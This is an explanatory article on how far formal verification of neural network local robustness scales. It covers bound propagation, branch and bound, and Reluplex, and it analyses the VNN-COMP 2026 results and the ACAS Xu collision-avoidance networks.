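# How far neural network verification scales on local robustness

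## What local robustness is and how a verifier proves it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can cover only part of it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first method, which handled networks with a single hidden layer, to 2001, and the first results on non-trivial networks to about 2017. Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

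A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove and enough computation to prove it. Much of what people want from a neural network, such as careful driving, has no exact statement. Local robustness does have one. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the requirement that every sample in the neighbourhood of a given input get the same label. We can therefore use local robustness to ask whether limited computation still prevents a proof when the property is fully specified. The answer depends on how the proofs work, which a network with two neurons is enough to show.

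### The property as a formula

A classifier computes one number for each class, the logit or score of that class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write $f_j(x')$ for the score of class $j$ on the input $x'$, and $t$ for the correct class of the given input $x$. Local robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ then says:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and every class } j\neq t:\quad f_t(x')>f_j(x').$$

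The formula is precise, since the image $x$, its label, the weights inside $f$ and the number $\varepsilon$ are all known before the verifier starts. It requires the network to output the correct class, while the sentence from Gehr and colleagues only requires the answer to stay the same. The two agree whenever the network classifies $x$ correctly, and researchers commonly skip inputs that it misclassifies. The property is local because it covers only one input and its surroundings, so a proof for one picture of a seven gives no guarantee for another.

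The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. One common norm, L∞ (L-infinity), is the largest change to any single coordinate. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.01 lets every pixel get lighter or darker by up to 0.01 at once. The other common norm, L2, is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without its norm. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and changing each of them by $\varepsilon$ gives an L2 distance of $28\varepsilon$, because 28 is the square root of 784. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports average certified radii of 0.228 in L2 and 0.00997 in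 L∞ for the same MNIST network.

There are too many permitted inputs to test them all. Even if each MNIST pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images to run, a number with 237 digits (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*).

Verifiers therefore turn the statement round and look for a single input that breaks it: some $x'$ inside the ball, and some wrong class $j$, with $f_j(x')\ge f_t(x')$. Such an input is a counterexample. If the verifier finds one, it has falsified the property, and if it can show that none exists, it has verified it. (The habit of treating the problem as a search for a satisfying assignment has an awkward side effect, which Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, explain: in this field "SAT" is the bad answer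 and "UNSAT" means that the property holds.)

Bunel and colleagues compress the search into one number. Define the margin

$$m(x')=\min_{j\neq t}\,\bigl(f_t(x')-f_j(x')\bigr),$$

which a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute. The network is robust at $x$ exactly when the minimum of $m$ over the whole ball is above zero. If the minimum is zero or less, the point that attains it is a counterexample. And the verifier does not need the minimum itself. Any number that provably lies below the minimum, and above zero, settles the matter. Almost everything that makes verification feasible comes from this slack.

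### ReLU, soundness and completeness

A typical network alternates between affine and activation steps. In the affine step, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. In the activation step, it passes the result $z$ through a fixed nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU is on when $z$ is positive, returning $z$ unchanged, and off when $z$ is negative, returning 0.

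Without ReLUs, the network would be a single affine map, and minimising the margin over an L∞ ball would be a linear program, which existing software solves routinely. The ReLUs make the problem NP-hard, but only because the verifier doesn't know which of them are on. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network affine again, but *N* ReLUs have up to $2^N$ on/off patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025), which is too many to check one at a time.

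Verifiers approximate, and the direction of their errors matters. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. A complete verifier decides every property of the networks it supports, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs, but it is usually faster. A verifier can be sound and incomplete, in which case its proofs are correct but it fails to prove some true properties. Some older papers use these terms differently. Bunel and colleagues, for example, use "unsound" for methods that can only refute a property, which most people would call attacks.

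### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Take the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x),\qquad x\in[-1,1],$$

and try to prove that $y\le 0.2$. One can read this as a robustness query on a toy classifier with one input and two classes: the given input is $x=0$, the radius is 1, the correct class has a constant score a hair above 0.2, and $y$ is the score of the wrong class.

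A person can quickly see that $y$ is 0 everywhere, because ReLU(2*x*) is always twice ReLU(*x*) and the two terms cancel. A verifier has to reach this answer by a method that also works on networks without such a pattern.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It is the simplest form of bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits on the values that neurons can take over the allowed inputs. Here $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The input of the second ReLU lies between −2 and 2, its output between 0 and 2, and half of that between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest second term from the largest first term gives $y\le 1-0=1$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove $y\le 0.2$, so an interval verifier would return "unknown".

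The slack arises because no input can make $y$ reach 1. That would require the first ReLU to output 1, which needs $x=1$, and the second to output 0, which needs $x\le 0$. An interval stores only a lower and an upper bound, not which $x$ produces each, so the calculation combines the first neuron's upper bound with the second's lower bound.

### Linear bounds

The remedy is to carry lines instead of numbers. Suppose that the bounds so far put a ReLU's input $z$ between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge 0$ the neuron is always on and its output is exactly $z$; if $u\le 0$ it is always off and its output is exactly 0. Neither case loses anything. The trouble comes from an unstable neuron, one with $l<0<u$, which the bounds allow to be on for some permitted inputs and off for others. For such a neuron a straight line above the ReLU and another below it will do:

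$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line goes through the origin with any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues give a short proof that both inequalities always hold, so soundness follows, at least in theory.

In the example both neurons are unstable. For the first, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, and the upper line gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le 0.5x+0.5$. The second enters with a minus sign, so an upper bound on $y$ needs its lower line, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)\ge 2\alpha x$. Put together:

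$$y\;\le\;0.5x+0.5-\alpha x\;=\;0.5+(0.5-\alpha)\,x.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, $x$ drops out and $y\le 0.5$. This is half the interval bound because the two terms now share a variable, and part of the dependence on it cancels.

The choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. Over $x\in[-1,1]$ the upper bound on $y$ is $0.5+|0.5-\alpha|$, so slopes of 0 and 1 both give $y\le 1$, no better than intervals. Fast-Lin, an early method, sets the slope to $u/(u-l)$, which is 0.5 here and gives $y\le 0.5$. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, and DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, both choose whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. That slope is 1 when $u>|l|$ and 0 when $u<|l|$. In this example the areas tie, so CROWN takes 1, DeepPoly takes 0, and both get $y\le 1$. Fast-Lin's advantage here may not carry over to other networks. On real MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks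 (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs), Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. No fixed rule is best everywhere, and later tools tune the slopes by gradient ascent for each query.

No slope brings the bound under 0.5, and neither does using both extreme lower lines at once. The two lower lines and the upper line enclose a triangle, the tightest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU. A tool called Planet introduced this triangle to verification. At $x=0$, the triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0.5 and the second to output 0, although both output 0 in the real network. The relaxation therefore includes a point at $x=0$ with $y=0.5$ that the real network doesn't produce, and it can't exclude that point because it treats each neuron separately. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to add inequalities that involve several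 neurons, known as cutting planes, or split the problem into cases.

In a deeper network, the lines for each layer refer to the layer before it. CROWN and DeepPoly substitute backwards until only the input variables remain, and only then plug in numbers. Singh and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden layers, in which plugging in the numbers early bounds one neuron by 4 and substituting all the way back bounds it by 3. Separate bounds on the two output scores allow the difference between them to be anything from −1 to 5.5, so the proof fails. Applying the same substitution to the difference itself shows that it is at least 1, so the proof succeeds. Verifiers therefore bound the margin between the scores rather than each score separately.

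At the input the verifier has a linear function $w\cdot x'+c$ to maximise over a ball, and the answer has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\bigl(w\cdot x'+c\bigr)=w\cdot x+c+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For an L∞ ball, the last term is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and for an L2 ball it is $\varepsilon$ times their Euclidean length. The computation needs no optimisation software. Zhang and colleagues give a running time of order $m^2n^3$ for a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, and they report bounding a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a true property. The property holds for the toy network, for example, but the method's bound of 0.5 is too loose to prove it.

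### Splitting into cases

Splitting the toy problem at $x=0$ gives two cases. For $x$ between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are off and $y=0$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, both are on, their outputs are exactly $x$ and $2x$, and $y=x-\tfrac12\cdot 2x=0$. Both cases satisfy $y\le 0.2$ and together they cover every permitted input, so the proof is complete.

This is branch and bound, a technique that optimisation researchers have used since 1960. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the property holds once the margin has a lower bound above zero in every subproblem, and any actual input with a margin below zero is a counterexample that ends the search. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, and the property is proved if the list becomes empty. At each step, the verifier takes one subproblem off the list, splits it, computes bounds for each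 part, discards the parts that the bounds already prove, and puts the rest back.

Tighter bounds leave the verifier with fewer cases to check. With intervals alone, it would get $y\le 0$ on the left half, which needs no further splitting. On the right half it would still get $y\le 1$, the same bound as before the split, because intervals do not connect the two terms. On a piece of the right half of width $w$, intervals give $y\le w$, so the verifier would have to keep halving until the pieces were an eighth wide. That makes nine cases in all, where linear bounds needed two. Tighter bounds take more computation per case, and much of the engineering in this field consists of balancing that against the number of cases.

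A verifier can divide a problem by cutting the input range or by splitting a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases. In the toy problem, cutting the input range at 0 is the same as splitting the first ReLU, but in general the two operations differ. Cutting the input range is simple and works well when there are few inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting ReLUs works better on large convolutional networks, and *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) draws the same conclusion from their results. It adds that on such networks the choice of which ReLU to split can determine whether a proof finishes within the time limit.

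Splitting on ReLUs also makes the method complete. Each split replaces one unstable neuron with two exact cases. Once no unstable neurons are left, every subproblem is a linear program, which ordinary software can decide.

Splitting on one unstable neuron gives two cases. If neither case settles the question, splitting both on the next unstable neuron gives four. With $k$ unstable neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about $10^{15}$ for 50. Stable neurons add no cases, so a large network with tight bounds can be easier to verify than a small one with loose bounds. A larger radius loosens the bounds and makes more neurons unstable.

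The doubling is a worst case, which verifiers avoid in two ways. Good bounds close many branches early. Each split also adds a constraint, which tightens the bounds elsewhere and can fix other neurons without further splitting, as in the toy problem, where deciding the first ReLU decided the second. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had fixed all the others. Their networks had 300 ReLUs, so this meant about 30 levels of splits, which could still produce a billion cases if no branch closed early.

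### The older exact routes

Before the current generation of tools, researchers mostly used or adapted general solvers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a program for Boolean logic, which handles the either/or choices, with a second program that checks whether the remaining arithmetic has a solution. Reluplex takes this approach. It gives every neuron a tentative value, temporarily allows some constraints to fail, and repairs them one after another with an extended version of the simplex method for linear programs. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) instead gives each unstable ReLU a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron of the toy network, with output $a$, the constraints are $a\ge 0$, $a\ge x$, $a\le\delta$ and $a\le x+1-\delta$. Setting $\delta=0$ forces $a=0$, and setting $\delta=1$ forces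 $a=x$. If $\delta$ can take fractional values, the last two constraints combine to give $a\le(x+1)/2$, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, the two leading SMT tools of the time, are both forms of branch and bound with particular choices of bound and splitting rule. MIP solvers use the same scheme. The early versions were slow. Reluplex can take several hours to find the nearest misclassified input for a single example on a network of 300 neurons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Later verifiers changed mostly the bounding step. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the combination of case splitting and bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors and still uses MIP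 for smaller networks, according to its developers' entry in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### A proof is different from a failed attack

An attack looks for counterexamples with much less computation than a verifier needs. It typically starts from the given input and follows the gradient of the scores towards a wrong answer, staying inside the ball. This scales to any network that one can run and differentiate. If the attack finds a counterexample, the network is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the counterexample. But as Brix and colleagues stress, failing to find one does not imply that the property holds.

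A small change to the toy network shows why. Add three more ReLUs that together make a narrow spike,

$$1000\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.299)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.301)\bigr].$$

This is 0 for almost every $x$ and rises to 1 at $x=0.3$, so the property $y\le 0.2$ is now false. But the output is flat outside an interval of width 0.002, so a gradient attack that starts anywhere else has no slope to follow. The bad inputs fill 0.08% of the range, so a thousand random samples would miss them all about 45% of the time. A sound verifier could not report this property as proven. A complete one would eventually find the spike, because some branch of its search contains the bad inputs and no correct bound can prove the property on that branch.

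Attacks and proofs complement each other because an attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point, and a proof gives a lower bound. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.05 shows that the true distance is at most 0.05, and a proof at radius 0.01 shows that it is more than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest $\varepsilon$ at which their proof still works, rather than fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance. On small networks, they compare this radius with the distance found by an attack and the exact value from Reluplex. The gap between the proven radius and the attack's distance combines weakness in the verifier with weakness in the attack, and only an exact method can separate them.

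### Standard and certified accuracy

A verifier proves robustness for one input at a time, and two percentages describe the classifier over a whole test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier has proven robust at the stated radius. Singh and colleagues also define the adversarial error, which is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong if an adversary may choose the worst point in the ball around each one. Computing this error exactly is usually infeasible, but attacks give a lower bound on it and proofs give an upper bound.

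Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 15 of those, a verifier proves 70 robust, and the remaining 10 are unsolved when time runs out. The network's standard accuracy is 95% and its certified accuracy is 70%. It is both correct and robust on between 70% and 80% of the images, and a stronger verifier or attack could narrow that range without any change to the network.

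Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, counts results by instance, which Ladner and colleagues define as a network, a property and a time limit. One instance might be a digit classifier with a single image, a radius and a limit of a few minutes. With more time or tighter bounds, each of the ten unsolved images could be proved robust or shown not to be. An incomplete verifier may never solve some of them, and a complete one may need longer than anyone will wait.

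## How the annual verification competition measures scale, and its 2026 result

VNN-COMP tests verifiers from different research groups on the same instances and the same kinds of machine. In July 2026 its organisers ran thirteen tools from eleven teams, and the winner solved nearly 94% of the instances in the main track. How much this result shows about scale depends on the time limits and hardware set by the rules, and on who chose the instances.

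### Time limits, machines and points

Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related instances) also sets the time limit for each instance. The limits in one benchmark may add up to at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks that exceeded this cap in 2026, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The limits average about 140 seconds per instance across the main track.

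These time limits are short. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, some of the original proofs took days and others never finished, but each instance now gets 116 seconds so that all 186 fit into six hours. The short limits may matter less than one would expect, because in the worst case, where every split doubles the work, a limit ten times as long allows only three or four more levels of splitting.

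The organisers run every tool themselves on machines rented from Amazon. Each team picks one of three machine types, which all cost the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the machine with 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The three tools that ran without a graphics processor finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

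A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A guess that is correct with probability $p$ therefore gains $10p-150(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 93.75%. Tools earn no extra points for answering faster within the time limit.

The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results. Every benchmark counts equally in the total, however many instances it has. The smallest in the main track has 12 instances and the largest has 1,080, so one instance of the first affects the total as much as 90 of the second. The best tool gets 100 points even if it solved only a handful of instances. The score is good for ranking tools, but the raw counts of solved instances are more useful for judging scale.

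The teams tune their tools for the benchmarks in advance. As the main safeguard, participants chose their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). According to the VNN-COMP website, the organisers also ask benchmark proposers for a generator that produces instances from a random seed, so a team can prepare for a type of network and property without knowing the exact instances. Not every team tunes its tool (the developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth, say it needs no tuning), but many of the results show what a verifier can do when the people who built it choose its settings. A newcomer using the default settings would probably solve fewer instances.

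### The 2026 result

α,β-CROWN won the main track, which the organisers call the regular track, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. According to its own developers, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, it had also won every year from 2021 to 2025. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 93.8%. The table gives the regular-track results of the first four tools and of two lower down that make useful comparisons.

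| Tool | Place | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 (78.2%) |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 (46.0%) |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 1,378 (40.9%) |

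Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple, a minimal verifier, as a baseline. It first runs a gradient attack. If the attack fails, it computes CROWN's linear bounds, then tunes their slopes. If the bounds still don't prove the property, it answers "unknown". It never splits a problem into cases. Kaulen wanted to know how much a person without special expertise or hardware could verify, and which benchmarks had become too easy to tell good tools apart.

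SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Proofs account for 1,438 of the 1,613 instances by which their totals differ. Some of this gap comes from coverage, since the organisers count SuperSimple as a participant in only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24. Some may also come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if a decent attack is enough to find most counterexamples and the leading tools' additional methods help with proofs.

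Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming, slopes tuned in the style of α,β-CROWN, and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which solved 56 fewer instances than a tool that a research group had been developing for years.

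Most of these techniques were already in the literature, so Vibecheck is better evidence that strong verifiers have become easy to implement than that AI has found a better way to verify. Its makers were also experienced. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older tool from the same university, and the competition's website lists Bak as one of its two general chairs. nnenum finished eleventh, but it is a weak comparison because it runs without a graphics processor. The final scores don't show how much of Vibecheck's design came from the two researchers and how much from the model.

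### What the 93.8% is made of

One benchmark, SafeNLP, supplies 1,080 instances, almost a third of the regular track. Its networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs takes as input. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains the encoded paraphrases of a sentence. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for 18 instances, about half a percent of the total.

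A pooled percentage therefore mostly measures how verifiers do on small networks. The winner left 209 instances unsolved in the whole track. Even if all of them were outside SafeNLP, it solved 91% of the instances there, so SafeNLP alone does not explain the high figure.

The winner's success rate may be much lower on the harder image classifiers. Four benchmarks test local robustness on networks that are large by the standards of this field or difficult to verify for other reasons. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet use small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, ViT uses small vision transformers, and the fourth is called Challenging Certified Training. Together they have 660 instances. If all 209 of the winner's failures were among them, it solved 451, or 68%, which is the lowest rate the published totals allow. The true rate is higher if some failures were elsewhere, but it is probably below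 93.8%, because the proposers of these four benchmarks deliberately included difficult instances.

At least seven of the 24 benchmarks, roughly a quarter of the track with 903 instances in total, test whether an image classifier keeps its answer under small changes to the pixels. Much of the track covers problems other than local robustness. One benchmark tests whether a network that predicts power flows stays close to the grid's physical limits, and another tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. A third, SAT ReLU, consists of random logical formulas that its proposer rewrote as neural networks so that the correct answers would be known in advance.

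### Easy instances out, difficult networks out

An ideal sample for measuring scale would combine networks that people use, randomly chosen test inputs and a radius that matters in practice. VNN-COMP's instances differ from this ideal in two opposite ways.

Proposers remove easy instances because a benchmark that every tool can solve doesn't help compare tools. The α,β-CROWN team dropped every CIFAR-100 image that plain CROWN could verify, and filtered TinyImageNet similarly. For ViT, it also dropped the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so neither the attack nor the quick proof works on most of the remaining instances. Verifiers therefore solve a much smaller share of such a benchmark than they would of ordinary test images.

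Challenging Certified Training shows how large this effect can be. Kaulen, who proposed it, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 5% of them. He then grouped the queries by running time and sampled from each group, so that 18 of the 60 competition instances, or 30%, came from those timeouts. This made the share of very hard queries six times as large with the same networks and verifier. The competition also allows only six minutes per instance on average, so some queries that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds may also have become unsolvable within the limit.

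Another proposal, ReluSplitter, makes easy instances harder by rewriting a network from an earlier competition so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. Its 120 instances in 2026 include both originals and rewritten versions. A verifier may well succeed on the original network and fail on the rewritten one, although the property is equally true of both.

However, proposers choose networks, radii and time limits that existing tools have some chance of handling. The ViT team made its transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, also to make verification easier, according to its proposers. CIFAR-100 keeps only two of the four networks it had in 2022. Its proposers also used CROWN's bounds during training, a form of certified training, which makes a network's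 robustness easier to prove.

The radii tend to be small as well. In ViT, each colour value of a pixel may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. MetaRoom, a benchmark about cameras on indoor robots, includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for that range does not cover a movement of a few centimetres, which is thousands of times larger.

The voting rule probably has the same effect. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the tool participants vote for it, and participants have little reason to vote for networks that their tools can't load. Benchmarks with fewer votes go to a smaller extended track, where α,β-CROWN had the best result on all six benchmarks in 2026.

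Some of the people who build the tools also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and Bak proposed or co-proposed three. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the organisers publish the instances, result files and scoring scripts so that others can check the ranking. But the overlap does mean that the difficulty of several benchmarks has been set relative to CROWN. These benchmarks filter out instances that CROWN can prove, which would have given easy points to most of the stronger tools, so the scores depend more on what a tool can do beyond CROWN.

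Removing easy instances makes verification look harder than it is for the chosen networks, while leaving out large networks and large radii makes it look easier than it would be for the networks people deploy. I see no reason for the two biases to cancel, and nobody can correct for the second using the competition's data, because the data excludes the instances needed to measure it.

### Why scores from different years don't compare

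Winning scores from different years can't be compared directly to measure progress, because they are on different scales. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, for a maximum score of 1,600, and 24 in 2026, for a maximum of 2,400. A tool's score also depends on its rivals. If a tool solves 60 of 100 instances in a benchmark and no other tool solves more, it gets 100 points. If a new competitor solves 80 the next year, the same tool with the same answers gets 75.

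Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and dropped a bonus for speed in 2025. In 2026, the organisers also became stricter about which counterexamples they accept.

Counting solved instances avoids the rescaling, but the instances still change between competitions. Proposers add benchmarks, retire networks and shorten time limits in response to earlier results, so tools can improve a good deal even if the percentage solved stays constant. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. For now, it is better to compare tools on networks and properties that have stayed the same, and the closest to that are the aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017.

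## Aircraft collision avoidance networks, 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor readings about a nearby aircraft and recommends whether to turn. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small prototype neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. In 2017, Katz and colleagues ran the verifier Reluplex on these networks, when earlier dedicated tools could handle only about 20 hidden neurons. Researchers have tested verifiers on the networks ever since.

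### The networks and their ten properties

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous recommendation. The developers used nine values for the time and five for the previous recommendation, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The recommendation is the option with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers conventionally choose the highest.

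Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad recommendation in an encounter that wasn't simulated. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down each cover a whole region of inputs. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and approaching. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, for any values of the five inputs.

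Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 closely resemble local robustness. Each requires one particular recommendation throughout a region, as local robustness does throughout a ball. The main difference is that a person chose the region and usually made it wide. Property 6, for example, covers every speed of both aircraft and distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet.

### How Reluplex searches

Simplex, the method that Reluplex extends, keeps a list of linear equations and, for each variable, a lower bound, an upper bound and a tentative value. The tentative values satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. Simplex repairs one violation at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold, until every bound holds or it finds a violation that no adjustment can repair.

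A ReLU isn't linear, so Reluplex gives each one two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first ignores the connection between them. When the output isn't $\max(0,\text{input})$, Reluplex makes a second kind of repair, changing one of the two variables to match the other.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate Reluplex on a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They ask whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, which makes the output too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex changes it to 0.5. This input is $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5 and the second ReLU's input becomes −0.5. The second ReLU's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found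 an answer without splitting on either ReLU.

A proof takes more work, because Reluplex has to rule out every possible assignment. After each split, it uses the equations to tighten the bounds. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the branch is impossible, and Reluplex looks for the split that caused the contradiction. For example, if it is eight splits deep and finds that the fifth was responsible, it can undo the last three at once.

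Delaying the splits helped Reluplex outperform general-purpose solvers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and timed out on the rest, while Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. The comparison probably put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because the encoding used one very large constant instead of the bounds that can be computed for each neuron in a mixed-integer program, which made the relaxation very loose.

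### What Reluplex could prove in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 171 combinations of network and property. It proved 130, reported counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The 166 that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder. Proving it took an average of 2.7 hours on the 41 networks where the proof finished. Checking Property 6 took 50 hours on one network. The search went 50 splits deep, which could in principle produce $2^{50}$ cases, but Reluplex made only 548,496 splits.

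Two of the properties were false. Property 2, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow, failed on almost every network tested. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous recommendation. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault already seen in simulation, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

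Katz and colleagues separately tested the local robustness of one network at five arbitrary input points, using five L∞ radii. The table gives the results for three of the points, with times in seconds.

| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proof, 57 | proof, 1 | proof, 6 |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 | proof, 53 | proof, 221 |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 | proof, 99 | proof, 1,331 |
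| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 | proof, 436 | proof, 4,344 |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 | proof, 863 | proof, 14,560 |

Reluplex settled all 25 queries in a little over nine hours, proving robustness in 19 and finding counterexamples in 6. At point 5, a radius ten times as large made the proof take about 2,400 times as long, though the volume of the region grew by a factor of 100,000. Small radii were easy even in 2017, and most of the difficulty in ACAS Xu comes from the wide regions of the ten properties.

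Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a given distance of each other to produce similar scores. A verifier can check this by placing two copies of the network side by side. This check involves twice as many ReLUs and is not restricted to a small region of inputs, and Reluplex could complete it only on small networks.

### The same properties in 2026

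VNN-COMP uses the ten properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 instances. It does not include the 25 local robustness queries. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit per instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Six more tools solved at least 95%, according to Ladner and colleagues.

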